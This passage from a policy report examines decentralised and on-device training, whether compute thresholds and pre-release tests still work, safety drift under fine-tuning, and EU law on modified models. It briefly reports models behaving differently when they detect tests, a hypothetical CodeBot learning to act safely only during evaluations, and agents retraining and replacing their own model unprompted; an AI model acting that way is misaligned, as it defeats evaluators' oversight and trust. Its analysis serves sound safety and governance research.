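If the sites then simply replaced their weights with the average, this would be federated averaging with racks of chips in place of phones. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) notes that the model turns out much better if each update also continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds. The copies drift apart between exchanges, but not so far that averaging ruins them. Sites can train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality, which cuts communication 500-fold.

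Compression reduces the traffic further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which participants exchanged changes to the model every 30 steps. They sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each plus a label for its position, and kept the remainder to add to later rounds. Compression shrank each exchange by a factor of 146. Together with the 30-step interval, it cut traffic about 4,400-fold compared with sending every number after every step. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds synchronising.

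Neither technique reduces the memory needed. Each participant in the Covenant run had to hold a full copy of a 72-billion-parameter model, and so needed at least eight NVIDIA B200s, which are high-end datacenter chips. In *Orion-100B*, a post by the start-up Macrocosmos, Cruz puts the cost at about $50 an hour and writes that "almost no one can join". Macrocosmos is promoting a rival method, but the hardware requirement supports the criticism.

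Macrocosmos and another start-up, Pluralis Research, instead split the model into stages, each on a different machine. Each stage sends its output, called activations, to the next, and the corrections travel back through the stages in reverse order. Each machine needs less memory, but the activations must cross the internet for every batch of text. Macrocosmos compresses them 64-fold, from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB, and Pluralis compresses them about 100-fold.

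### The largest runs so far

Covenant-72B is the largest completed training run over the internet by total compute. Nous Research's Consilience used somewhat more text but a smaller model, with 40 billion parameters. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called it the largest such run up to then. Orion-100B had more parameters than either, but Macrocosmos only meant to show that its system worked and stopped the run after two days to save money. Pluralis-8B used the most consumer hardware, and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes that run in detail.

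The compute figures below are estimates from C ≈ 6PD, except for Pluralis-8B, where the company measured the total.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 participants at a time, each with at least 8 B200s |
| Consilience, first run (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Machines of approved participants |
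| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 330 contributed machines, just over half with gaming cards, plus the company's own |
| Orion-100B (2026, stopped early) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 older datacenter chips at five US sites |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B. It did so with a little over half of Llama 2's training compute, although better training data may explain part of that. Llama 2 came out in 2023, as *ImportAI 449* notes. Consilience scored 24.2%, about what random guessing would get, so a large training run over the internet doesn't guarantee a useful model.

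Frontier runs still use far more compute than decentralised ones. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the biggest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less than models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience, so it did little to narrow the gap. Even an academic-style project can use more compute than these runs by training on conventional hardware. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open model with 23 billion active parameters, which is being trained on 18 trillion tokens using donated GPUs. Pre-training is due to end on 1 December. The full run would use about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is five times Covenant-72B's total and a quarter of the EU threshold.

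The Pluralis run is the closest thing to a test of whether ordinary people's computers could train a language model. It lasted 40 days and averaged about 9 × 10^15 FLOP per second, which 18 H100s could match at half their peak speed. The contributed machines were more powerful than typical home computers. Each needed at least 24 GB of graphics memory and 80 GB of RAM, and the median machine had 504 GB of RAM, which suggests that many were servers. Pluralis also ran 44 of its own machines alongside about 61 contributed ones at any time.

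However, Epoch AI calculates that the largest decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because start-ups would have to attract a vast amount of hardware. It estimates the possible scale from two existing networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network as valuable as Bitcoin's could supply about 3 × 10^27.

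So a decentralised run could quite plausibly cross the EU's current threshold within a few years, but reaching the frontier looks much harder. The Folding@home figure is also optimistic, since protein simulations split easily into separate jobs and training a single model doesn't.

### Six million devices

The example device from the previous section, which trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 tokens a day, does about 1.75 × 10^18 FLOP of learning in a year. The number of devices needed to reach the EU threshold together is:

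10^25 / (1.75 × 10^18) ≈ 5.7 million

A popular phone model can sell that many units in weeks. But the same computation would take only about 640 H100s running for a year at half their peak speed, which would cost about $10 million at the rental price used earlier. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites a similar estimate of $7–10 million by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

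If the six million devices did not combine their updates, they would produce six million slightly different versions of a small model, each of which had learned from only one person's text. No single model would have been trained with the total of 10^25 FLOP.

If the devices did combine their updates, the result would be one 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 210 trillion tokens, or about 26,000 tokens per parameter. A common rule of thumb is that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a compute budget. By that rule, a developer with 10^25 FLOP would train a model with about 290 billion parameters. The fleet's model would be far too small to make good use of so much text, much of which would be people saying similar things to each other.

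Some of the work would also cancel out, as it did when phones A and C moved the same weight in opposite directions. A related problem with DiLoCo is that its results get worse as the number of copies grows. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5, and extending this trend suggests a factor of 6 for 10,000 copies. For six million copies the factor would be about 21, so the fleet's 10^25 FLOP would achieve about as much as the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Nobody has tested anything close to that scale, so the estimate is very rough.

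Adding up everyone's compute can mislead even in a small project. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a model from an open competition in summer 2026. Participants trained challengers to the best version so far, and a challenger replaced that version only if it was reliably better at predicting text. Of 2,163 contests, 203 produced a new best version. The total would include compute spent on the losing challengers, even though they did not become part of the final model.

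**Bandwidth.** At two bytes per weight, an update to the whole 8-billion-parameter model is 16 GB. A home connection could upload that in about 36 minutes, so a nightly exchange is possible. But if all six million devices did this, the coordinator would receive about 96 million GB a day. It could use a small sample of devices each night, as federated learning normally does, but then most of the fleet's learning would go unused. Small adapters would be much easier to send, since one with 15 million weights is only 30 MB, but they can hold less new knowledge.

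**Memory.** Devices could train a larger model by splitting it among themselves, as Pluralis does. Fully training a 500-billion-parameter model takes about 4,000 GB of memory for the weights, gradients and running averages. If each phone could spare 4 GB, one copy of the model would need a chain of 1,000 phones, and every batch of text would have to travel along the whole chain and back.

**Unreliable devices.** During the Pluralis run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the system coped. In smaller tests, however, training got worse when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging. Google's team simulated a run on 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year. The system spent only 18% of its time on useful work when the chips formed one block that could not continue without the failed ones, and 86% when they were divided into 16 groups that could continue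 independently. Phones are much less dependable than those chips because their owners unplug them every morning.

Better methods will probably reduce all of these problems, and none of them makes fleet learning impossible. For now, they make a fleet a poor substitute for a datacenter for training a frontier model. A fleet is better suited to improving a small model with data that only the devices have.

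### What regulators can observe

Datacenter monitoring relies on physical and commercial signs that are hard to avoid leaving. Few of them exist for a fleet of consumer devices.

| Sign | Large datacenter | Consumer devices |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Large orders of specialised chips from a few suppliers | Ordinary sales of phones and computers |
| Power | Tens or hundreds of megawatts at one site | A few watt-hours a day in each home |
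| Cloud customers | Accounts and bills show who rented how many chips | None, apart from any servers the coordinator rents |
| Network traffic | Mostly inside the building | Regular exchanges with a coordinator or other devices |

Scaling up the iPhone measurements gives an average draw of roughly one megawatt for the six million devices. That power would be spread over six million homes, and no electricity company could tell which phones were learning and which were just charging. Network traffic is a more useful sign, but updates look much like other uploads, and trying to identify them on home connections would seriously intrude on people's privacy.

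Some of the difficulty comes from spreading the work over a year. The 640 H100s that could do the same arithmetic in that time would use about half a megawatt, which is also far too little to stand out among datacenters. Monitoring large sites works best for finding frontier runs, which need tens of thousands of chips at once, and was never a reliable way to find every run just above 10^25 FLOP.

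Most of today's decentralised training still leaves the usual signs. Covenant's participants needed chips that people mostly rent by the hour, and Orion ran in commercial datacenters. But each company supplying the computing sees only its own part of a run. Harned points out that President Biden's order applied its reporting rule for clusters to single datacenters, so a run spread over several sites might have fallen outside it. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, used the same speed thresholds but did not require the computers to be in one place. Kryś and colleagues expect a run divided among cloud companies to be hard to recognise unless those companies share information, and they think work on customer checks is moving too slowly.

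Kryś and colleagues still expect export controls on chips to stay relevant, because decentralised training changes where the chips can be without reducing the number needed. Large companies can also quickly adopt any technique that improves decentralised training, so the companies with the most chips are likely to stay ahead.

### Does decentralised training end compute thresholds?

Dean Ball thinks decentralised training could make compute thresholds unworkable. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written for Hyperdimensional around autumn 2024, he considers proposals to make datacenters verify the identity of customers who rent enough compute to train a large model. If a developer can divide a run among many facilities, each may supply too little compute to trigger the check. He expects the technology to improve because nearly everyone in AI would benefit from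 it, including large companies short of electricity, universities with few chips and Chinese developers under export controls.

He was right about the direction. When he wrote, he was unsure whether training could work across sites with different owners or across different kinds of chips, and the Pluralis run has since done both. He called training on millions of personal devices unlikely, and nothing since then suggests otherwise for frontier models.

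His argument is stronger against customer checks than against the thresholds themselves. The EU counts the total compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are, so spreading a run over 50 sites changes neither the total nor the developer's duties. But the regulator loses an independent way to catch a developer who reports a false total or none at all. Epoch AI similarly concludes that decentralised projects limit the size of model that regulators can control by watching large datacenters.

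Regulators could instead focus on the organisations that a fleet depends on. The Pluralis run was "permissionless" in that anyone could apply, but the company decided who got in. Its server received 3.3 million requests to join and rejected 99.98%, mostly because the run was full. It checked that each machine had suitable hardware and was running unmodified software. Pluralis gave each admitted machine a short-lived credential and could remove the machine by not renewing it. The company also tracked progress and saved copies of the model. Avraham and colleagues stress that no participant ever holds all the weights, which would make it harder for an outsider to test the model, but Pluralis had its own machines in every stage and so had access to all the weights.

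Covenant-72B also had a coordinator of sorts. Software called a validator scored each participant's contribution and chose which ones to include, and the updates passed through storage at the internet company Cloudflare. In Google's design, a central program combines the updates. A regulator could require the person or company that runs each of these systems to report the total compute, test the model or stop the run.

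Two other parties could have duties. Devices need training software, and Apple and Google largely control what phone apps can do in the background. If the devices start from an existing model, its developer could assess in advance what the model might learn. A fleet of six million phones would most likely be run by a phone maker or the company behind a popular app, and regulators can easily find companies of that size.

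This approach has weak points. Pluralis has published its code, so others can run the system without the company. The developer of an open-weight model has little control over copies that people have already downloaded. A coordinator may be in a country that doesn't cooperate. Kryś and colleagues also warn that some projects want to remove the coordinator, so that participants check one another's work and no one can switch the system off. As of mid-2025, they knew of no training system that had fully achieved this.

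Decentralised training therefore makes compute thresholds harder to enforce, but not meaningless. A training run large enough to matter still needs a great many machines, and so far each such run has had an identifiable organisation behind it. A computer that learns alone from its owner's data needs no coordinator, and a regulator could not tell from its purchase, power use or network traffic what its model had learned.

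## Do tests before release still tell regulators anything?

Pre-deployment evaluation avoids one weakness of counting compute, because evaluators can test a model without knowing which chips trained it or where. A small model with a dangerous skill can fail such a test even if its training compute was too low to attract attention. But the result is only useful if people use the model that was tested.

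Evaluators test the one set of weights that the developer gives them before release. They run automated sets of questions, ask experts to try to draw out forbidden answers (red-teaming) and observe how the model handles tasks with software tools. Their findings apply to those weights and those methods. With better tools or more time to reason, the same model may later do more than the tests showed. Test results can mislead even when the weights stay fixed, because frontier models sometimes behave differently when they detect signs of a test (Apollo Research, 2026).

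Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and has only a limited ability to exploit security flaws. After release, it updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

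Over six months, security researchers talk to CodeBot about vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting those vulnerabilities. Users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so it learns to refuse less. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more carefully only during tests. The evaluators' report no longer describes the model that people use, even though nobody has attacked it. But in January 2026, Barez thought continual learning at scale was still "pretty far by AI timelines" for frontier models.

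### Abilities and tendencies

Wilf-Townsend distinguishes changes in what a model can do from changes in what it tends to do. CodeBot's growing skill is an example of the first, and its weaker refusals are an example of the second. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, call these changes in capability and propensity. Planning a chemical synthesis is a capability, while honesty and refusing to help with a nerve agent are propensities.

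Propensities can change in surprising ways. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe how rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. In more worrying experiments, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly in unrelated situations. Composer's habit of asking questions to put off risky edits was also a change in propensity, in a product people were using.

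Test results about capabilities probably stay valid for longer. A year of ordinary use is unlikely to add much general ability to a small model, for the reasons given earlier. Evaluators often also test a version without the safety training, which shows what the model could do if its refusals disappeared. If that version can't help anyone build a weapon, the released model won't gain the ability just by losing its refusals.

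Test results on refusals depend on safety training, which currently comes near the end of development. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this a "last-mover advantage" and argues that continual learning would remove it, because each later update could weaken what the safety training taught.

### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety training

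In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training on as few as 10 examples could compromise a chat model's safety, and that even harmless data could weaken it (recounted in Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*). One explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. It teaches the model to open with a refusal, and further training can easily change that opening.

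Several papers from 2026 examine the effects of successive rounds of fine-tuning. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained adapters for Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, on medicine, then law, then programming. The model trained three times on 5,000 harmless examples for each subject, which works out to about 940 weight updates per subject. A longer experiment added finance and science.

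The safety score averages three results: how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful it is and how free it is of social bias. The last column of the table shows the effect of the paper's protective method, also called SafeAnchor.

| Subjects learned so far | Ordinary training | With 10% safety examples mixed in | With SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
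| Medicine, law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Medicine, law, programming | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| The same and finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| The same and science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

Ordinary training on three subjects cut the model's safety score by more than half. Its score on a general-knowledge exam barely moved, from 46.1 to 44.8, and its average on medical, legal and programming tests rose from 38.2 to 62.7. A company that checked only whether the model was still good at its job would have seen an improvement and missed the drop in safety. The safety score of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a French open model, also fell by more than half, from 88.7 to 39.2.

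Guo and colleagues' average of 91.4 implies at least 74% on the truthfulness test, while Bach and colleagues measured about 38 to 50% with newer models on a test of the same name. The two teams probably scored it differently, so Guo and colleagues' figures are best compared with one another rather than treated as absolute measures.

Bach and colleagues found the same general pattern with another method. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. They used each dataset once, which took about 470 updates for the general instructions. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 2.1% of harmful requests and LLaMA-3.1-8B with 3.2%. Averaged over the four stages, the rates were 36.7% and 44.2%. The third model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 16.6%.

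The damage may depend on what a model learns last. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on programming, German summaries and science questions in all six orders. Each task took 936 updates in plain fine-tuning. Both models complied with more harmful requests afterwards, and much of the variation came after the final task. Guo and colleagues also tried six orders of their three subjects, but the final scores differed little, ranging from 40.5 to 44.9.

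Screening the data is only a partial solution. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that toxicity detectors can catch openly harmful examples, but that harmless-looking examples can weaken safety without setting them off.

### Remedies and their costs

SafeAnchor is designed to stop new learning from weakening a model's refusals. Before training, it uses 500 safety examples to find the directions of weight change that most affect safe behaviour. It then removes any movement along those directions from each update. For example, in a model with only two weights, if a change along (1, 0) would weaken refusals and training on the new task produced an update of (3, 4), SafeAnchor would apply (0, 4) instead.

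In practice, SafeAnchor relaxes this rule in layers that matter less for safety. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests and retrains it briefly if the refusal rate has dropped by more than 5%. The protected model learned almost as much as the unprotected one, averaging 61.4 on the medical, legal and programming tests, compared with 62.7. When the researchers added text designed to defeat refusals, the protected model still refused 78.4% of harmful requests, compared with 31.2% for the unprotected one.

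The safety score still falls by about two points per subject. Guo and colleagues tested no more than five subjects, but if the decline continued at the same rate for another 15, the model would lose about 30 more points.

Bach and colleagues instead leave out the examples that would change the weights most. Many of these are questions with very short answers, which clash with the longer answers a chat model has learned to give. Training on examples with a moderate effect reduced average compliance with harmful requests from 36.7% to 10.2% on Qwen2.5 and from 44.2% to 18.3% on LLaMA-3.1. Training on fewer examples does not explain most of this, since a random selection of the same size reduced compliance only to 31.1% and 31.9%. The method adds about 51% to the computation, which would be a problem on a phone that already overheats.

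Replay can restore refusals but also make a model refuse harmless requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety examples into each task and trained the models to give the approved answers. Mistral's compliance with harmful requests ended up 51.1 percentage points lower than before any fine-tuning, so the original model had complied with more than half of them. But its refusal rate on harmless requests that sounded dangerous rose by 53.4 points. When the researchers instead trained it to match the original model's predictions on the same 500 examples, compliance with harmful requests fell by 5.4 points and wrongful refusals rose by 5.1.

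*Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) cautions that retaining a measured ability does not make a deployed model safe, because training that preserves the original model's abilities can also preserve its undesirable behaviour. It therefore recommends separate tests of safety, bias and privacy.

### From the laboratory to everyday use

These experiments used adapters on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Such models are small by frontier standards, and Guo and colleagues cite evidence that larger ones may revert to their earlier behaviour more strongly. But they are about the right size for studying on-device learning, since phones and laptops can train adapters for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

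The amount of training is realistic too. If Guo and colleagues' examples averaged 200 tokens, each subject involved 3 million tokens, as many as the example device from earlier would learn from in a month.

The training material is less realistic, because researchers fed the models thousands of similar examples on one subject and then switched to another. A personal assistant would learn from a mixture of messages, recipes and work documents, perhaps with smaller updates, and the variety might protect it as replay does. But a device rewarded for satisfying its user could learn directly to stop refusing requests, as CodeBot did. There is little evidence yet for either possibility. Pacchiardi and colleagues call such failures plausible in models that update their own weights, based partly on evidence from one-off fine-tuning.

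A model can also be retrained without a person deciding to do it. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, reports controlled experiments in which agents doing routine software maintenance retrained and replaced their own underlying model without being told to.

The gradual loss of refusals matters most to people who did not want it, such as a child using the family computer or an office whose assistant reads emails from strangers. It matters less for someone with bad intentions, who can already remove the refusals from a downloaded model.

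### Gains that come from outside the model

Learning after release is one of several reasons a model can turn out more capable than its evaluators thought. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, discuss others in the position paper *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They use "non-model gain" to mean an improvement that does not come from a better base model.

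They describe three main types. Inference gain comes from inference scaling, and one such technique let a 4-billion-parameter model match OpenAI's otherwise much stronger o3-mini. Systems gain comes from tools, prompts, software around the model or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. For example, Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and it found a previously unknown security flaw. Asset gain comes from something few people have, such as classified data or government expertise in nuclear physics.

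Goemans and colleagues list continual learning separately from these three types, alongside robot bodies and the effects of mass use, as a limit on model-level governance that may emerge later. They write that a model that kept learning could drift into unsafe behaviour if malicious users fed it bad data or if it accidentally unlearned its safety training.

The label "non-model" fits in that the improvement happens in copies, after the developer has finished the base model, though it is slightly odd for a process that changes a model's weights. It is more useful for regulators to know that evaluators already cannot predict everything people will do with a model whose weights never change, and that learning after release would add to that uncertainty.

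Goemans and colleagues expect model-level governance, including dangerous-capability tests and the safeguards based on them, to remain relevant, and they want to add other measures to it, such as oversight of companies and cloud services. They also consider the objection that the base model still limits what anyone can build on it. The best-known demonstrations of systems gains did use models at or near the frontier. They answer that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability even if the frontier stays ahead.

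That answer is reasonable for software that anyone can copy, but weaker for ordinary learning on one device, which produces a single copy adapted to its owner's habits.

Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly ask what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than what is the most it could ever do. For a model that learns on a phone, evaluators would need to ask what its owner could teach it in a year.

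### Rehearsing a year of learning

Evaluators could test the learning procedure as well as the weights. The developer would give them the base model and the software that updates it, and they would run the two together through months of simulated use.

Simulating on-device learning would be cheap for small models because it takes little compute, which is also why it stays below compute thresholds. A year of the example device's learning costs less than $2 on a rented chip, so evaluators could simulate 10,000 users for under $20,000. Having a model of the same size write the users' text would add about a third to the number of operations, and testing each copy with 1,000 questions every simulated month would add about a tenth.

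Pacchiardi and colleagues propose "trajectory elicitation sandboxes", in which many copies of a system learn through long series of interactions. Evaluators could script the inputs, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they would switch off learning and test each copy's capabilities and propensities, to estimate how often normal use makes a copy dangerous and how much effort an attacker would need to do the same. Making the simulated users realistic would be difficult.

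The results could also be used to train a monitor that takes a copy's current state and its next inputs and predicts how the copy will change. Bigelow and colleagues have done something similar for in-context learning, with a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as more evidence is added to its context. Predicting the effects of months of weight updates is a much bigger task.

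Pacchiardi and colleagues see two ways the plan could fail. One is chaos, as in weather forecasting, where tiny differences grow until prediction fails. If the difference between two copies doubled with every update, a gap of 0.001 would exceed 1 after ten updates. Two phones with almost the same history could then behave very differently.

Simulations could also miss a rare outcome. A learning system may settle into one of several stable states, depending on its history. Every simulated copy might settle into a harmless state while an unusual history leads a real copy into a harmful one. Evaluators can use simulations to find harmful states but not to rule them out, and an attacker would be looking for those states too.

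Developers might be able to design systems that avoid some of these problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest update rules that bring copies closer together over time, limits on how much experience a system can build up, and software that pauses or reverses learning when predictions become unreliable. They don't know how serious chaos or hidden states would be in practice, and recommend starting with existing systems to find out.

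The paper by Pacchiardi and colleagues is a proposal and doesn't include a working sandbox or monitor for language models that change their own weights. The published tests they found cover narrow tasks that use context and memory. The fine-tuning experiments come closer in one respect, because they test a model after each of several rounds of weight updates. But these experiments stop after three to five subjects, and no simulated user reacts to what the model has learned. Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe their recommendations to developers as voluntary and leave the connection to law for later work.

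### Limits on change

Regulators might instead limit how far a released model can move from the version that passed the tests. Barez suggests setting "drift bounds" and re-evaluating a model whenever it exceeds them. The difficulty is choosing what to measure.

One obvious option is to limit the distance between the old and new weights. Earlier research described by Bach and colleagues found that a model stays safe within a region around its original weights, then becomes unsafe quite suddenly at the edge. But training can shrink that region, so a limit that was safe at release might be too loose a few months later. When Bach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the examples that changed its weights the most, its average safety margin fell to 62% of the original.

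Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that limiting weight changes is not enough even at the start. A layer's output depends on its weights and on the signals it receives from earlier layers. Leaving out a scaling factor, the change in output is roughly:

change in output ≈ W × Δh + ΔW × h

W and h are the layer's original weight and incoming signal, and ΔW and Δh are the changes in each. Suppose W is 4, h is 1, ΔW is 0.01 and Δh is 0.5. The output changes by about 4 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.01, almost all of it because of the changed signal.

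For a given prompt, the internal signals associated with refusals can change only if weights in earlier layers change. A strict enough limit on weight changes in every layer would therefore keep the model's behaviour close to the original, but it would also prevent much useful learning. To address this, Peng and colleagues constrain both the weights and these signals.

Barez hopes researchers will eventually be able to monitor such signals directly, to check that the parts of a model responsible for refusals have survived its latest updates. This would be faster than asking thousands of questions and might give an earlier warning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results suggest that this kind of monitoring is not ready. The researchers tracked the "refusal direction", a pattern of internal signals that separates harmful from harmless requests. The replay method that reduced harmful answers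 most also moved this pattern further from the original than the gentler method did. The Llama model mostly kept refusing even after the researchers deleted the pattern. A monitor that relied on the pattern could have raised a false alarm about a model whose refusals had become stronger.

### Comparing copies with the original

It may be more practical to compare what the models do. *RADE*, a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, has a simple measure for this. *RADE* (2026) gives successive versions the same test requests and counts how often the type of outcome changes, for example from refusing to answering:

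D = requests with a different outcome / all test requests

If 12 outcomes out of 1,000 change, D is 0.012. Someone still has to look at the 12, because some changes may be improvements. D also doesn't measure changes in an answer's content. If a model used to give a vague reply about explosives and now gives an accurate recipe, D stays at zero because the model answered both times. *RADE* therefore recommends checking the answers separately.

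Comparing each version only with the one before it could also hide gradual change. If 1% of outcomes changed every night and none changed back, D would never exceed 0.01, but after 60 nights 60% of outcomes would differ from those of the version evaluators approved. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for the software that plans a self-driving car's movements, avoids this by scoring successive weight updates against the version first deployed. It also counts the situations in which an updated planner does worse and reports the worst stage, so a good average can't hide a dangerous lapse.

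This is probably the closest published example of what a regulator would want. But testing is easier for driving than for a general assistant, because evaluators know better what a planner should do and which situations to test.

### A few versions or a few billion

All these methods are more practical when learning happens centrally. If Cursor released a new Composer every five hours, it would have about 1,750 versions to test a year and could replace a bad one with an earlier version. Cursor's code-completion tool, Tab, has even shorter cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours, according to the position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026).

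Expert red-teaming does not fit into two hours, so a company would have to run quick automated checks on every version and have experts examine one at intervals, like the recurring inspections Dwarkesh Patel suggests. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* also recommends testing in live use. For example, the ride-hailing company Lyft alternates between two versions of its system to measure the effects of each. That works for waiting times, but a company should be able to learn that its model has stopped refusing dangerous requests before real harm occurs.

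If each of the six million devices from the previous section updated its model locally every night, together they would produce more than two billion versions a year. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing after every update ideal but infeasible when updates are frequent and differ between users.

A very basic check might be possible. Guo and colleagues used 200 harmful requests to decide whether a model needed more safety training. The example device takes 16 seconds to write a 1,000-token reply, so it could answer 200 requests at that length in about 53 minutes, compared with 80 minutes for the day's learning. But such a check could only find weaker refusals, not new skills, and the device's owner might be able to skip it.

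Testing a random sample of copies would take far less work than testing every copy. If evaluators tested 3,000 and found no dangerous one, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 were dangerous. Among 5.7 million devices, that could still leave as many as 5,700 dangerous copies. Sampling is useful for finding problems that ordinary use causes in many copies, such as models gradually refusing fewer harmful requests. It is unlikely to find a single owner who has deliberately taught a model something dangerous, and that owner probably wouldn't volunteer for the sample. Evaluators have a better chance of anticipating such misuse if they try to teach the base model the same thing before release.

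## How does current law treat a model that changes after release?

Several laws already deal with AI that changes after release, but their drafters mostly had in mind a company updating its product, not a copy that learns by itself on its owner's phone. Some rules depend on how much compute the change uses, and others on what the system is for or what harm it does.

Some of these rules do not apply yet. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or as safety parts of regulated products. The new dates in the table come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

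| Rules | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Apply since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027. |
| EU rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
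| California's SB 53 | Reportedly in force since January 2026 |
| US law on planned changes to medical devices | In force since December 2022 |
| EU's revised Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and standards bodies were still working on the rest.

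### The one-third rule

Under the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the market is its provider and has legal duties for it. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the result. In its guidelines, the European Commission reserves this for modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, it uses a simple test:

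compute used for the modification > original training compute / 3

The new provider's duties cover only the modification. For example, the provider might add details of its own training data to the existing documentation. However, if the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider must also assess and reduce that risk, because the Commission thinks the original provider could not have foreseen such a large change.

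If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

The example device from earlier trains an 8-billion-parameter model that took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, so the limit is about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. At 1.75 × 10^18 FLOP a year, the device would reach it in about 330,000 years. A gaming card training non-stop would need about 180 years, or about ten and a half if the owner had to use the substitute figure. Even an owner who reached the limit would probably not become a provider, because a provider has to supply the model to others in the course of a commercial activity.

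A company that pools updates could reach the limit quickly. When a developer merges or averages weights, the Commission counts the compute used to train all of them, and this would apply to federated averaging. About 330,000 of the example devices would together use a third of the base model's compute in a year, and a fleet of 5.7 million would do so in three weeks. If the company had taken the base model from another developer, it would then become the provider of the version it sent out. Among other things, it would have to publish a summary of the training data, which would be awkward when the data are private messages that never left people's phones. After about ten months, the total compute, including the base model's training, would pass 10^25 FLOP, and the stricter duties would apply.

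The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the one-third rule applies only to companies other than the original developer. Anything the original developer does to the model after the main pre-training run starts counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so no amount of later training makes it a new model. The developer's existing duties continue. The Commission also expects the developer to track the model's total compute throughout that lifecycle, in case the total reaches 10^25. This is hard to reconcile with the recital that describes the total as compute used before deployment. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

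It is less clear who modifies the model when a phone updates its own weights. The Commission suggests considering who controls the weights. If the phone maker can reset or replace them remotely, there is a good case that it is doing the training. If the owner can copy the weights and train them with any software, the owner looks more like the one modifying the model.

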